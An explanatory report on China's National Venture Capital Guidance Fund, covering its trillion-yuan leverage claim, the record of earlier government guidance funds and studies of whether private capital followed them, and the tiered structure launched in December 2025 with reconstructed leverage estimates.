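# China's National Venture Capital Guidance Fund: the trillion-yuan plan of 2025 and its leverage claim

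## The announcement of March 2025 and what it promised

The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund (国家创业投资引导基金) is a Chinese state fund that backs young technology companies, mostly by putting money into other funds that buy stakes in them. Chinese officials use the term "guidance fund" for a fund that a government starts with public money to draw other investors into industries the state wants to promote. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, set up the fund with the Ministry of Finance. It began operating on 26 December 2025 with 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) of government money, according to *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025). The one trillion yuan in that title, ten times as much, comes from a press conference nine months earlier.

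Zheng Shanjie, the NDRC's director, gave the figure on 6 March 2025, during the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. He said the fund "will bring in nearly 1 trillion yuan of local funds and social capital" (将带动地方资金、社会资本近1万亿元), as 熊, 欧阳 and 连 (2025) reported in the China Securities Journal. He added that it would concentrate on "hard technology", meaning fields such as photonic chips, AI and biotech, where research takes a long time and entry is difficult. It would also invest for the long term and on market terms, and tolerate more failure.

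It is less certain who announced two other parts of the promise, the fund's 20-year term and its fields of investment. CGTN's *China to establish national venture capital fund to drive innovation* (2025) attributes both to Zheng, while Global Times' *China to set up national venture capital guidance fund* (2025) attributes them to a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. Zheng probably announced the trillion-yuan figure from the podium, and his agency probably gave the other details to CCTV the same day.

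The fields were AI, quantum technology and 氢能储能, which English-language outlets translated as either "hydrogen storage" or "hydrogen energy, and energy storage". The second is more likely to be right, because *“航母级”基金即将入场* (张, 2025) quotes specialists who treat hydrogen and storage as two industries at different stages. Yicai, a Shanghai business news service, added biomanufacturing, robots with AI ("embodied AI") and 6G, which come from the previous day's annual government work report. Most of the money was to go to companies at the seed and start-up stage, and some to small and medium-sized firms at a slightly later stage.

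The fund had no separate allocation for AI. Officials presented it again in May 2025, as the first of 15 measures on technology finance. *Expand Financing Support to Science and Technology Enterprises* (Zhao, 2025) includes no amount for the fund as a whole or for any one field.

### How one fund multiplies another

In a venture fund, investors such as pension funds, insurers, companies, rich families and governments promise money for a fixed term. A manager uses it to buy minority stakes in young companies and later sells them, ideally after a stock market listing. The manager earns a yearly fee and a share of the profits. Many of the companies fail, so a few big successes have to cover the losses. A fund commonly lasts seven to ten years, with the first half spent buying stakes and the second half selling them. That is short for a company trying to build a quantum computer, and a manager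 whose fund is about to expire may have to sell just when the company needs another round of money. Twenty years would leave room for two successive generations of ordinary funds.

A fund of funds, or parent fund, picks fund managers and can leave the choice of companies to them. Suppose the central government puts 10 million yuan into a parent fund, and a province and a state bank add 10 million each. The parent fund uses this 30 million to buy 30% of several venture funds (its sub-funds), whose managers raise the other 70 million elsewhere. The sub-funds then hold 100 million yuan in total, including 10 million from the central government.

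Leverage, in the sense that matters here, is total capital raised divided by the central government money put in. It has nothing to do with borrowing. In the example it is 10, and it comes from two steps multiplied together:

leverage = (parent fund ÷ central money) × (1 ÷ parent fund's share of the sub-funds) = 3 × 3.33 = 10

The second step is touchy. If nervous investors hold back and the parent fund has to take 50% of each sub-fund, the total falls to 60 million and leverage to 6. The port city of Xiamen shows how low it can go at a single tier. For one of its venture funds, 厦门市人民政府办公厅's *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025) raised the ceiling on the government's share to 70%. At that ceiling each public yuan brings in only 43 fen of anyone else's money, which makes a multiple of about 1.4. (It is also easy to cheat by accident: adding the parent fund's 30 million to the sub-funds' 100 million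 counts the 30 million twice.)

"Social capital" (社会资本) means any money from outside government budgets, including money from state-owned firms and state banks, according to a translators' note in Georgetown University's English version of a policy document by the General Office of the State Council (2025). If state-owned companies supplied 50 million of the 70 million yuan in the sub-funds and private investors supplied the other 20 million, social capital would total 80 million yuan with the state bank's share, but only 20 million would be private. Leverage would be 10 however the money was split between state and private investors.

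Finally, a fund's size can be measured in three ways. Target capital is what the fund hopes to raise, committed capital is what investors have promised, and paid-in capital is what they have handed over. Suppose the sub-funds' outside investors promise only 30 million of the targeted 70 million yuan, and after two years all investors together have paid in 30 million, including the central government's full 10 million. Leverage is then 10 on target capital, 6 on committed capital and 3 on paid-in capital. Such gaps also occur in practice. Government guidance funds had targets of about 12.19 trillion yuan by the end of 2023, while a member of China's political advisory body put the money under management in government investment funds at about 4.5 trillion in mid-2024. Both figures appear in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图* (杨, 2025), though they may not cover the same funds.

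### Why in 2025

Chinese venture capital was short of money, especially long-term money. At a State Council briefing in June 2024, which the Zhengzhou city government (郑州市政府) republished, NDRC officials said the industry lacked "long money" and was short of capital to invest. Managers with money complained that they couldn't find projects worth backing. Xu Junming, who runs a private equity firm in Beijing, told Zhang (张) in March 2025 that funds were under heavy pressure in raising money and selling their stakes.

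By mid-2024, 杨 reports, state-controlled and partly state-owned institutions also supplied more than 80% of the capital committed to Chinese private equity and venture funds. The loose meaning of "social capital" therefore matters, because if the trillion yuan came from the usual investors in the usual proportions, most of it would be state money in some form.

*风投业如何助力中国人工智能产业实现更好发展* (Yuan, 2025) describes further problems in AI investment, where investors think short-term and enter and leave the field together, and where state and private capital divide the work poorly.

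The official remedy was "patient capital", money whose owners accept waiting many years for a return. China Policy's *launching a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* traces the push to a central conference on finance in October 2023. *我国私募股权投资市场发展动态、国际比较及相关建议* (刘, 2024) records that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called on 30 April 2024 for developing venture capital and expanding patient capital. The State Council, China's cabinet, followed in June with 17 measures on venture capital. The central government had used this kind of fund before, launching a venture guidance fund in 2007 with 1 billion yuan.

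In January 2025, two months before Zheng spoke, the State Council's General Office issued new rules for government investment funds. Its Document No. 1 of the year set out 25 measures on how governments at every level should run them. The measures imply past failures without listing them. Governments are to stop funds from copying one another, leaving money idle, competing with private firms for profit and crowding out social capital (displacing investment that would have come anyway). They are also to merge funds that overlap and fix those that raise or invest money too slowly. He Jie, the political adviser behind the 4.5 trillion figure, described the problems more bluntly in 杨's article, saying that the funds crowd into the same fields, draw in too little social capital and guide investment less well than hoped.

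The document also contains outright prohibitions:

- Governments may not set up funds in order to lure companies to their area.
- Local governments may not pay for their contributions with illegal borrowing, and may not force state-owned firms or financial institutions to contribute.
- A government may not, in principle, run duplicate funds in the same field.
- Officials may not use administrative orders to interfere in daily management or in the choice of investments.

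The General Office was softer on some points. It only encouraged local governments to reduce or drop reinvestment requirements (返投), which make a fund they back invest a set amount in their own area. Counties needed a higher government's approval to set up new funds; a further State Council document in June 2026 banned new county funds in principle, according to 王 (2026) in *从扩规模到提质量*. On losses, the General Office told evaluators to stop judging a fund by a single project or a single year. China Policy's *new national VC fund signals a shift in tech strategy* reports that the city of Guiyang went further at about the time of Zheng's announcement, allowing its funds for very young companies to lose up to half of their paid-in capital.

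Several of these rules make a large multiple harder to reach. The ban on forced contributions means that the NDRC has to persuade the provinces, banks and state firms from which much of the trillion would have to come. The General Office also allowed governments to take a bigger share of venture funds than of other funds. This may well be sensible where private investors are scarce, but a bigger public share means lower leverage. The office encouraged venture funds to work through sub-funds, but it wanted the sub-funds to buy into companies directly and told officials to keep the number of layers down, which limits how much stacking funds can add to the total.

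### A trillion of what?

Zheng described the trillion yuan as money the fund would draw in from others. The state's own contribution would be additional, and he gave no figure for it. Much of this detail was lost within hours.

China Daily's *Fresh measures set to help create new growth drivers* (2025) kept the structure of the claim but said the money would come from local governments and "the private sector", which misclassifies state banks as private investors. CGTN made the same substitution. Reuters kept "social capital" but omitted local governments and the word "nearly". Global Trade Alert's *Plan to establish a CNY 1 trillion National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) gave a trillion yuan as the size of the fund itself. The International Federation of Robotics' *China to Invest 1 Trillion Yuan in Robotics and High-Tech Industries* (2025) names China as the investor in its headline,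 but its text correctly refers to capital that the fund should attract. In May the metals-market site SMM published *National Venture Capital Guidance Fund of Nearly $100B Officially Launched* (2025). Its dollar figure is wrong on any reading, since a trillion yuan was then about $138 billion.

The confusion continued after the launch. On 26 December 2025, the day Zhu wrote of a "CNY1 Trillion" fund, Caixin, another Chinese business outlet, published *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). Both were describing the same fund, but Caixin's figure covered only the central government's money, while Zhu's also included all the money that might later be added.

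Officials have also changed how they describe the figure. In February 2026 Pan Xiaodong, secretary general of the Ministry of Science and Technology, gave 1 trillion yuan as the fund's estimated total scale, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). If that total includes the state's 100 billion yuan, other investors would have to supply 900 billion, rather than the full trillion needed to bring the total to 1.1 trillion. Pan's version is therefore easier to achieve, though the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

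The trillion is not a budget on either reading. Unlike a budget, which a government can decide to spend, it depends on what provinces, banks, companies and private investors decide to do, and Zheng set no deadline short of the fund's own 20-year term. According to the technology news site 集微网, his opening remarks that day listed more than 5 trillion yuan of state money for investment in 2025, including special treasury bonds, local government bonds and investment from the central budget. He mentioned the venture fund separately, under industrial policy, and gave no sum for it. The official English notice, Xinhua's *China to establish national venture capital guidance fund* (2025), is one sentence long and gives no sum either.

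The state's share was unknown in March 2025, so commentators guessed at the multiple. According to China Policy's summary, Tian Lihui, a finance dean at Nankai University in Tianjin, estimated that the layered design could multiply capital 5 to 10 times. The summary gives no calculation for this range. Fang Jianhua, a fund manager in Hefei, estimated that sub-funds could reach up to 4 trillion yuan if the parent fund supplied 30% of their capital. The parent fund would need about 1.2 trillion yuan for that, so Fang seems to have taken Zheng's trillion as the starting money and multiplied it again, which nothing in Zheng's wording supports.

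Tian's range is more useful because we can use it to estimate how much state money the plan would need. If he meant total capital divided by state money, raising a full trillion yuan from others would take between 111 billion yuan of state money (at 10 times) and 250 billion (at 5 times). The central government put in 100 billion. Pan's version of the promise, the easier one to meet, would therefore need a multiple of 10, the top of Tian's range, and Zheng's would need 11, which is above it.

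## What earlier guidance funds raised, and whether private money followed

A multiple of 10 or 11 is consistent with the design of China's earlier guidance funds. Most of them aimed to raise 70 to 80% of their capital from outside the government budget, which gives a multiple of 3.3 to 5, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A parent fund then usually supplies no more than 20 to 30% of a sub-fund's capital, according to *政府投资基金* (Lin and Tang, 2026), which multiplies the money by at least 3.3 again. Together the two steps would give a multiple of 11 or more. In practice the funds raised much less, which is the main reason to doubt the trillion-yuan figure.

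### Two decades of growth

Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district started the first guidance fund in 2002. In 2005 the NDRC formally allowed central and local governments to set up such funds, and the central government's own scheme followed in 2007. The sums stayed small for years. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China* (Wei, Ang and Jia, 2023) puts the funds' target at 15.67 billion yuan for 2010 and 2.99 trillion yuan for 2016, when governments set up more than 400 funds.

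Lin and Tang trace the boom to a 2014 State Council notice that banned much of what local governments had been using to attract companies, such as tax rebates, subsidies and cheap land. Local governments still had to compete for companies, and they were allowed to do so through funds that bought shares. Cities and counties set up nearly 80% of the new funds in 2016. Provinces with weak industry and strained budgets made the most use of these funds relative to the size of their economies. Many of the funds existed to bring factories to a particular place, and attracting private capital was at best a secondary aim.

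By early 2020, China had 1,741 guidance funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, according to figures from the research firm Zero2IPO cited by Luong and colleagues. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, or 43% of the target. That total includes the governments' own contributions, so it overstates what the funds raised from other investors.

Nobody has a firm count of the funds. *创投引导基金能否发挥引导作用?* (Bian and Zhou, 2020) cites a different data firm's count of 1,311 funds and 1.97 trillion yuan in mid-2019. Lin and Tang report more than 2,000 funds and 8 trillion yuan of commitments at the end of 2024, but a chart in the same article shows 1,627 funds and 3.35 trillion yuan. The gap between the target and the money raised within a single count is more reliable than any of the totals.

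### What went wrong

Wei and colleagues found that only 480 of 1,849 guidance funds, or 26%, had reached their target by the end of 2021. More than 61% were still raising money, so the others can't all be counted as failures, though many of them probably dated from the boom of 2015 to 2017.

The executives whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in Beijing blamed a shortage of good partners. The best venture firms dislike the government's conditions and can raise money without it. Weaker firms accept the conditions, but other investors are least willing to back them. One private equity executive added that local governments in rich coastal provinces could supply up to 70% of a fund's target, while those in northern provinces might put in only 10% and leave the fund's managers to raise the rest. If this is right, the funds that reached their targets tended to have little leverage. With a 70% government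 share, the whole fund is only 1.4 times the government's contribution, compared with 10 times for a 10% share. The central government's 100 billion yuan is also about 10% of the planned trillion. One executive's account is thin evidence, and northern provinces have other problems, but the comparison suggests that the national fund may struggle to raise the rest.

Some investors also fail to provide the money they promised. In 2018, a manager told a state newspaper that a contract to run a 10-billion-yuan guidance fund had collapsed because the local government couldn't pay (Luong et al.). By 2024 such complaints were common. An employee of a parent fund told the China Securities Journal that state funds were finding it increasingly hard to turn commitments into money for projects (Yang Wanyu 2024, *打破耐心资本“梗阻” 创投新生态亟待建立*). In the middle of that year, 318 guidance funds managed 4.52 trillion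 yuan, 80% of the 5.67 trillion they had planned. That share is much higher than CSET's 43%, but the sample is much smaller and probably leans towards large, established funds. New investment by Chinese parent funds of all kinds fell to 294 billion yuan in the first half of 2024, 21% less than a year earlier.

The whole venture market was in trouble by then. In *How State-Owned Equity Funds Respect Market Rules*, Yue (2024) reports an industry researcher's view that 2023 was arguably the hardest year in the market's history. Foreign investors, who had supplied 91% of the money raised in 2006, had mostly left, according to Kwan in *China's VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*. The guidance funds' difficulties in 2024 were therefore partly due to the wider market, but the national fund has to raise its money in that same market.

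Money that does arrive may not be invested. Wei and colleagues found investments by only 633 of the 1,849 funds, or 34%. This probably overstates the problem, because their database contains only deals with a public record. State auditors who checked 36 funds in 2018 found only six that had never invested. A fund can stall when local leaders change, because leaders get credit for announcing funds and their successors would rather announce new ones. In 2016 Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, set up a big data fund with a state-backed insurance investment fund. The insurance fund was to supply 20 to 30 billion yuan, and the whole scheme was to attract 100 to 150 billion. The provincial leader behind Guizhou's big data plan moved to another post in July 2017, and Wei and colleagues could find no investment by the fund up to 2021.

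#### Whose money it was

A fund may reach its target without attracting any private money. The best-known example is the national chip fund of 2014, which raised 138.72 billion yuan in its first phase against a target of 120 billion. Its large shareholders were the Ministry of Finance, the investment arm of a state bank, the state tobacco company, a Beijing government investment company and China Mobile. Luong and colleagues quote a commentator who said that private investors put in nothing. In Shandong, provincial auditors reported in 2018 that government and provincial state-owned firms had supplied 80.52% of the capital in four provincial funds.

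The most damaging figure comes from a 2016 national audit of 235 funds in 16 provinces, but the two English-language studies interpret it differently. Wei and colleagues report that private capital made up 15% of the money raised. Luong and colleagues quote the audit as finding that "only 15% of funds in place actually raised social capital", which seems to mean that 15% of the funds raised any private money. "Funds in place" is probably a literal translation of a Chinese term for paid-in money, so Wei and colleagues' reading is more likely. On that reading, each yuan of government money came with about 18 fen of private money, making the total raised about 1.2 times the government's contribution.

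State investors have a reason to prefer guidance funds. A former senior official told Luong and colleagues that a state firm can say it was following policy if it loses money in a guidance fund, but has to answer for losses with an ordinary venture manager. This is a bad sign for attracting private capital, but it could help the national fund reach its trillion yuan, since money from state firms counts towards the total. Kwan describes contracts that try to attract private investors by giving them back their capital and a set return before state investors receive anything. He still concludes that the private money in parent funds and sub-funds is limited.

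#### Late and local investments

Guidance funds were supposed to back young companies that private investors consider too risky. A state financial news outlet reported in 2018 that 6.41% of their investments were at the seed stage and 18.69% at the start-up stage, while 73.5% went to companies that were expanding or already mature. Officials have to preserve the value of state assets, and the manager of a failed start-up investment may face auditors, so investing in a company that is about to list is much safer.

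The same fear affects how funds end. In 2024 state investors were suing fund managers in batches to get their money back when funds expired, and the managers in turn were suing companies to make them buy back their own shares, Tang Jincao of the China Fund of Funds Research Center (母基金研究中心) told Yang. A company that has spent its money on research can't easily buy back its shares. Some governments responded by giving funds longer terms. Guangdong's second semiconductor fund, set up at the end of 2023, runs for 17 years.

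Reinvestment requirements restrict a manager's choice further. Lin and Tang report that local governments commonly ask a sub-fund to invest 0.5 to 2 times the government's contribution locally. This is easy in Shenzhen but hard in a province with few technology companies, where a manager may buy stakes just to meet the quota. Jin Yuhang, who runs a venture firm in Sichuan whose investors used to be mostly private, told Caixin that he felt like a "Minister of Investment Promotion" (*Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 1)*, 2025). Some governments have relaxed their terms. A consultant who reviewed more than 60 local funds in 2017 found that many required managers to invest 50% of the money locally, down from the 70% that was normal a few years earlier.

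The national fund's closest precedent is a good counterexample to much of this. In 2015 the central government set up a venture guidance fund for emerging industries with a target of 40 billion yuan, which also worked as a parent fund. One of its main parts, run by the state investment company SDIC, raised about 18 billion yuan, including money from the Postal Savings Bank and private investors. It put 80% of its investments into early-stage companies, according to Wei and colleagues, who treat it as a success. They do not give the private share of the 18 billion, which would be the most useful figure here. Luong and colleagues, despite their criticism, also think guidance funds are very likely better than the direct subsidies they replaced.

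### Did private investors follow?

A guidance fund that raised too little money and spent it badly could still attract private investors to a company, if they took the fund's stake as a sign that the company was sound. Three Chinese studies tested this and reached three different conclusions.

Xu Ming (2021), in *政府引导基金是否发挥了引导作用*, used 2008–2017 data on 1,232 companies listed in Shanghai or Shenzhen that had received venture capital or private equity before listing. Of these companies, 127 had also received guidance money through a sub-fund. If guidance funds lead other investors, they should invest first. Among the 112 companies with both guidance money and venture capital, the guidance fund invested first in 6, on the same day as the first venture investor in 68, and later in 38.

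Companies with guidance money had sold about 8.7 percentage points more of their equity to other investors. Xu calls this a false effect, because it includes investors who invested before the guidance fund did. When he removed them, the difference fell to 3.2 points, and the difference in the amount of money was no longer statistically significant. When he also removed those who invested on the same day as the fund, he found no positive effect. He also found no significant change in the companies' research spending.

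This method cannot show who persuaded whom in the 68 same-day cases, which are presumably joint investments. The guidance fund may have convinced the private investor to sign by promising to take part, or it may have followed the private investor's lead, and the dates would be the same either way.

Bian and Zhou studied 6,324 financings of 2,637 companies between 2006 and 2018, all before any stock market listing. They tested whether a private venture firm was more likely to join when a guidance fund was taking part or had done so in the previous five years. In the raw data, private firms joined 66% of the financings with past or present guidance money and 64% of the others. After allowing for a company's age, profits, industry, location and earlier investors, Bian and Zhou estimated that a guidance fund raised the chance of a private firm joining by 1.8 percentage points in the same year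 and by 1.7 to 2.4 points in each of the next five.

The paper adds these up to 12.4 points, but each is only about 2 points. For guidance funds with non-state managers, the sum is 15.1 points. For those with state managers, the paper gives 8.7, although the six yearly figures in its table add up to 10.5. With either figure, the total is higher for non-state managers, as expected.

Bian and Zhou found that private firms invested about 3.1 million yuan less in a financing that a guidance fund joined, but 1.1 to 1.5 million more in each of the following five years, for a net gain of 3.4 million. They explain the initial drop by noting that a company raises a limited sum and the guidance fund supplies part of it. That explanation is reasonable, but it also describes crowding out within a single deal.

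Because guidance funds may simply pick companies that private investors like anyway, the researchers used the number of guidance funds in a company's city as a source of outside variation. The effect in the same year fell to 1.0 point but stayed significant. This method works only if the number of guidance funds in a city is otherwise unrelated to private investment, and a city with many of them may well attract private investors for other reasons.

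Cong, Li and Gu (2019), in *国有创投资本对民营资本的引导效应研究*, studied investment by province as well as by deal. Provinces adopted guidance fund policies in different years, so they could compare investment before and after each policy with investment in provinces that had not yet adopted one, a method known as difference-in-differences. After a policy, total venture investment in a province was about 34 billion yuan a year higher. Private investment was about 22 billion higher, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero (its t-statistic is 1.36, and the usual threshold is about 2). The increase of 14 billion in private money for high-technology start-ups is statistically significant. The results therefore give only weak support to the paper's conclusion that private investment grew overall, and better support to its conclusion about high technology.

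Cong, Li and Gu studied 44,236 investments that private venture firms made between 1998 and mid-2018. They compared firms that had registered with the government, and could therefore receive guidance money, with firms that had not. After the policies, registered firms moved towards companies that were about four months older and at a later stage of development, though in earlier financing rounds. The researchers suspect that managers were working around a common rule that companies must be less than five years old, by choosing companies just under the limit. They cite the average company age of 4.77 years, but this is weak evidence because the average covers every investment in the sample, including those by firms the rule did not bind.

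#### Why the answers differ

The companies Xu studied had all listed and all had private investors, so they were the ones that least needed a guidance fund to vouch for them. His finding of no effect is therefore weak evidence about start-ups that might otherwise have attracted no investors. Bian and Zhou included companies that never listed, for which a fund's backing can matter more as a signal to investors. Cong, Li and Gu could also detect indirect effects, such as a new venture firm opening because a province had announced a fund.

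The studies also define "following" differently. Xu counts a private investor only if it invests after the guidance fund and, in his strictest test, on a later day. Bian and Zhou also count one that joins the same financing. Cong, Li and Gu count any rise in private investment in the province, whether or not the money had any connection to a guidance fund. Xu's definition is the strictest and, unsurprisingly, gives the weakest effect.

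None of the three studies measures leverage as the national fund's promoters use the word. The trillion yuan would come mostly from investors who put money into the regional funds and sub-funds. Xu's study and Bian and Zhou's start one step later, when a sub-fund or guidance fund buys into a company, so they miss any private money already inside the fund. The provincial totals come closer, but a province can gain private investment at its neighbour's expense, and reinvestment requirements encourage this. Adding up the provincial gains would therefore exaggerate the national effect. The data also stop in 2017 or 2018, before the worst years for private fundraising.

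Xu found that guidance funds invest late, and Bian and Zhou found that they prefer older and more profitable companies. Cong, Li and Gu found the same preference among private firms with access to guidance money. The national fund has promised to depart from this pattern by putting most of its money into seed and start-up companies.

Lin and Tang, who reviewed the research in June 2026, call its conclusions clearly divided and suspect that they are too favourable. Many studies use listed companies because the data are good, yet more than 99.5% of guidance fund investments are in unlisted ones. Researchers who look only at the winners will overrate the funds' results. Papers with positive findings are also easier to publish. (The first objection does not apply neatly to Xu, who used listed companies and still found nothing.)

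Lin and Tang's data cover about 24,000 investments and 6,400 exits, nearly 40% of which were stock market listings. They think funds may be holding on to their other investments because selling at a loss invites an investigation, which would make the high share of listings a poor measure of success. China has made listings harder since 2023, and many funds from the boom reach the end of their terms between 2024 and 2028. If Lin and Tang are right, the national fund is asking investors for money just as their old investments are failing to pay out.

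### From the old funds to the new one

Before Zheng's announcement, the financier Fang Fenglei and the venture capitalist Chen Wei both argued for a national parent fund because local ones were fragmented and inefficient. An AI-generated summary of such proposals in Caixin's *Venture Capital in China Flounders as State Takes Over (Part 2)* (2025) describes one that would have raised 1 trillion yuan over five years from treasury bonds, local government bonds, insurers and pension funds, and given local governments no say over investments. The sum is the same as Zheng's, but government borrowing would have supplied part of it, so less would have depended on attracting other investors.

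Kwan, an economist at the Nomura Institute of Capital Markets Research, comes closest to applying the sceptics' case to the national fund. He criticises state-led venture capital in general for imposing local quotas, being too cautious and attracting little private money, but he mentions the national fund only in a note on its three tiers. Extending the criticism of earlier funds to this one is therefore an inference, and some of their faults are more likely to apply than others.

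The Ministry of Finance pays for the national fund, so a mayor's departure cannot leave it without support, and the ministry is unlikely to run out of money as a poor city might. The provinces and state firms that have to supply much of the rest of the money are less dependable, and they are often the same investors that were slow to pay in 2024. Managers of state money will probably remain cautious as long as they fear being investigated after a loss.

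The national fund's three regional funds cover some of the richest parts of China: Beijing and its surroundings, the Yangtze River Delta, and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Guangzhou. Earlier guidance funds in the east reached their targets more often than those in the west and north-east, so money should be easier to raise in these regions. But a 2014 study by Yang Minli and colleagues, which Cong, Li and Gu cite, found that guidance funds crowded out other investors in provinces with a mature venture market and attracted them where the market was undeveloped. The regions where the national fund has the best chance of raising its trillion yuan may therefore be the ones where private investors would have invested the money anyway.

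## The fund launched in December 2025 and the arithmetic of its trillion

The national fund has three tiers. The top tier is a company, National Venture Capital Guidance Fund Co Ltd, which the government set up on 21 July 2025 with 100 billion yuan of central money. The company invests in three regional funds, which put most of their money into sub-funds and invest the rest directly. A yuan of central money may pass through the company, a regional fund and a sub-fund before it reaches a start-up. Other investors can add money only at the second and third tiers.

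Huo Fupeng, the company's chairman, said at the launch that the central government was "fully funding" the top tier, according to Ouyang's *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (2025). The Ministry of Finance is therefore presumably the only shareholder. Huo also directs the innovation-driven development centre of the NDRC, the state planning agency.

The money comes from the central budget, since national rules of January 2026 define a national-level fund as one that the State Council approves and the central government funds. It is unclear which part of that budget it comes from, or how much of the 100 billion yuan the ministry has handed over. Chinese company law normally gives shareholders up to five years to pay in the capital they have promised, so the company may not have the full sum yet.

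### The regional funds

All three regional funds have state-owned managers, which China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) lists along with their tasks. CICC Capital, part of the sovereign wealth fund China Investment Corporation, manages the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund and must bring in banks, insurers and securities firms. SDIC Unity Capital manages the Yangtze River Delta fund. Its parent, SDIC, ran the part of the 2015 national fund that Wei and colleagues considered a success. Shenzhen Capital Group manages the Greater Bay Area fund and is expected to find a wider mix of investors.

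In February 2026 CICC Capital handed the role of managing partner to a new company, of which it owns 51%, as 刘 (2026) reported in *创投引导基金增资 3家险资机构“尝鲜”*. Another China Investment Corporation company owns 28%, the insurer New China Life 11%, and two Beijing government investors 5% each. New China Life has also invested in the regional fund that the new company manages.

Reports of the launch disagree about how large these funds are. Ouyang wrote that Huo expected them to exceed 50 billion yuan in total, while China Daily reported over 50 billion each. According to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025), the funds registered on 22 December 2025, four days before the launch, with 29.646 billion yuan for Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, 47.1 billion for the Yangtze River Delta and 45.05 billion for the Greater Bay Area. These amounts add up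 to 121.8 billion, so "in total" was almost certainly a mistake, but none of the funds had yet reached 50 billion.

It became true within about ten weeks. The Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund raised its registered capital to 50 billion yuan on 28 February 2026, and 刘 reported soon afterwards that all three funds had grown past 50 billion. *粤港澳基金完成第15笔直投，约四成投向半导体* (王, 2026) puts the Greater Bay Area fund at 50.45 billion. Given 刘's report, the fund more likely grew, but one of its two figures could be a typing error, because in units of 100 million yuan (亿) the old and new figures are 450.5 and 504.5, the same digits in a different order.

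The regional funds therefore have a little over 150 billion yuan of committed capital between them.

At the launch, the regional funds also signed documents with their first 49 sub-funds and 27 companies, in fields including chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces and aerospace. Zhu's article on the launch describes the sub-funds as already formed, but Ouyang calls the documents "investment intents", and Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) calls them preliminary agreements. By mid-March 2026, the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund had signed contracts with four sub-funds and one company, according to GMT8 Press' *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds, Tianjin landed the first batch* (2026).

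### Rules against old faults

Most of the fund's rules answer a known fault of earlier guidance funds, though some of them leave a way round.

The fund has ten years to invest and ten more to sell its stakes, according to Zhu. In *国家带头，再干一件大事* (2025), 玉渊谭天, a current-affairs account of the state broadcaster, calls this the longest term of any national-level fund and blames shorter terms for pushing investors towards mature companies. The longer term may not help every start-up, because most of them will deal with a sub-fund. If a regional fund joins a new sub-fund in the regional fund's tenth year, the sub-fund has at most ten years before the regional fund must close, which is no longer than usual.

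Early-stage projects received only about 9% of Chinese venture money in the first half of 2025, according to 玉渊谭天. The partnership agreements therefore require each sub-fund to put at least 70% of its capital into seed and start-up companies. The rule mainly covers companies up to their Series A round, usually the first large sum a company raises from professional investors. Only about a quarter of earlier guidance funds' investments went to companies this young.

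Xinhua applies the 70% to the whole fund's capital, which would be stricter than applying it only to the sub-funds. If the sub-funds receive 80% of the regional funds' money, the narrower rule would reserve 56% of that money for young companies.

"Early stage" is a loose term, but two limits make it more specific. The fund is to back companies valued at less than 500 million yuan, and a single investment may not exceed 50 million yuan. Managers may choose companies just under the valuation limit, as Cong, Li and Gu suspected they did with an older rule on company age.

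According to 刘, the regional funds must put at least 80% of their money into sub-funds, whose average size may not exceed 1 billion yuan. Professional managers therefore choose most of the companies. The size limit also keeps the sub-funds small enough for investments in small companies to be practical. A fund of 1 billion yuan can invest all its money in 20 stakes of 50 million, while a fund of 10 billion would need 200.

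A regional fund cannot be the largest investor in a sub-fund, so its share must stay below half, and other investors must put in more than one yuan for every yuan it invests. Local governments that supplied up to 70% of earlier funds could not have met this condition. However, the largest investor does not have to be private and could be a city government or a state-owned firm.

At the launch, Bai Jingyu of the NDRC told reporters that the national fund has no reinvestment requirement, so managers have no local quota to fill. It is less clear whether a city that invests its own money in a sub-fund can still ask for a quota, since the General Office only discouraged such requirements.

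Guo Fangming of the Ministry of Finance promised that the ministry would judge the fund by its policy results and its compliance with rules, rather than by short-term losses on one project or in one year. If the ministry keeps to this, managers will have less reason to wait to invest until a company is about to list. But the other state investors in a sub-fund have their own auditors, who have made no such promise. Bai also announced online monitoring and on-site checks, so officials may still worry about being faulted on procedure even if they won't be questioned about a loss.

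The plans for selling stakes look less like a break with the past. 玉渊谭天 complains that clauses forcing companies to buy back their shares make founders afraid to take investment, but its article then lists share buybacks among the ways the regional funds and sub-funds will get their money out. Investors and managers were suing over buybacks in 2024.

### From 100 billion yuan to a trillion

Officials have given the result of their calculation but do not seem to have published the steps. The sums below are reconstructed from the fund's rules and the sizes of the regional funds, and no official has endorsed them.

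If the national company puts all of its 100 billion yuan into the regional funds, they will have about 150 billion in total, or 1.5 times the central money. If 80% of this goes into sub-funds, they receive 120 billion, and 30 billion is left for direct investment. Officials at the launch expected more than 600 sub-funds. If there are 600 with 1 billion yuan each, they and the direct investment add up to 630 billion, or 6.3 times the central money.

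The Greater Bay Area fund's own projection is lower. 王 reports that the fund expects to create sub-funds worth more than 130 billion yuan and to invest 10 billion directly. The total of 140 billion is 2.8 times the regional fund's 50.45 billion. If three regional funds of 50 billion each did as well, the total would be about 420 billion yuan, or 4.2 times the central money.

The table compares these two estimates with what would be needed to reach the trillion under Pan's reading (a trillion in total) and Zheng's (a trillion on top of the state's money). Amounts are in billions of yuan.

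| Scenario | Sub-funds | Direct investment | Total | Regional funds' share of the sub-funds | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Bay Area projection applied to all three regions | 390 | 30 | 420 | 31% | 4.2 |
| 600 sub-funds of 1 billion yuan each | 600 | 30 | 630 | 20% | 6.3 |
| Pan's version of the trillion | 970 | 30 | 1,000 | 12% | 10 |
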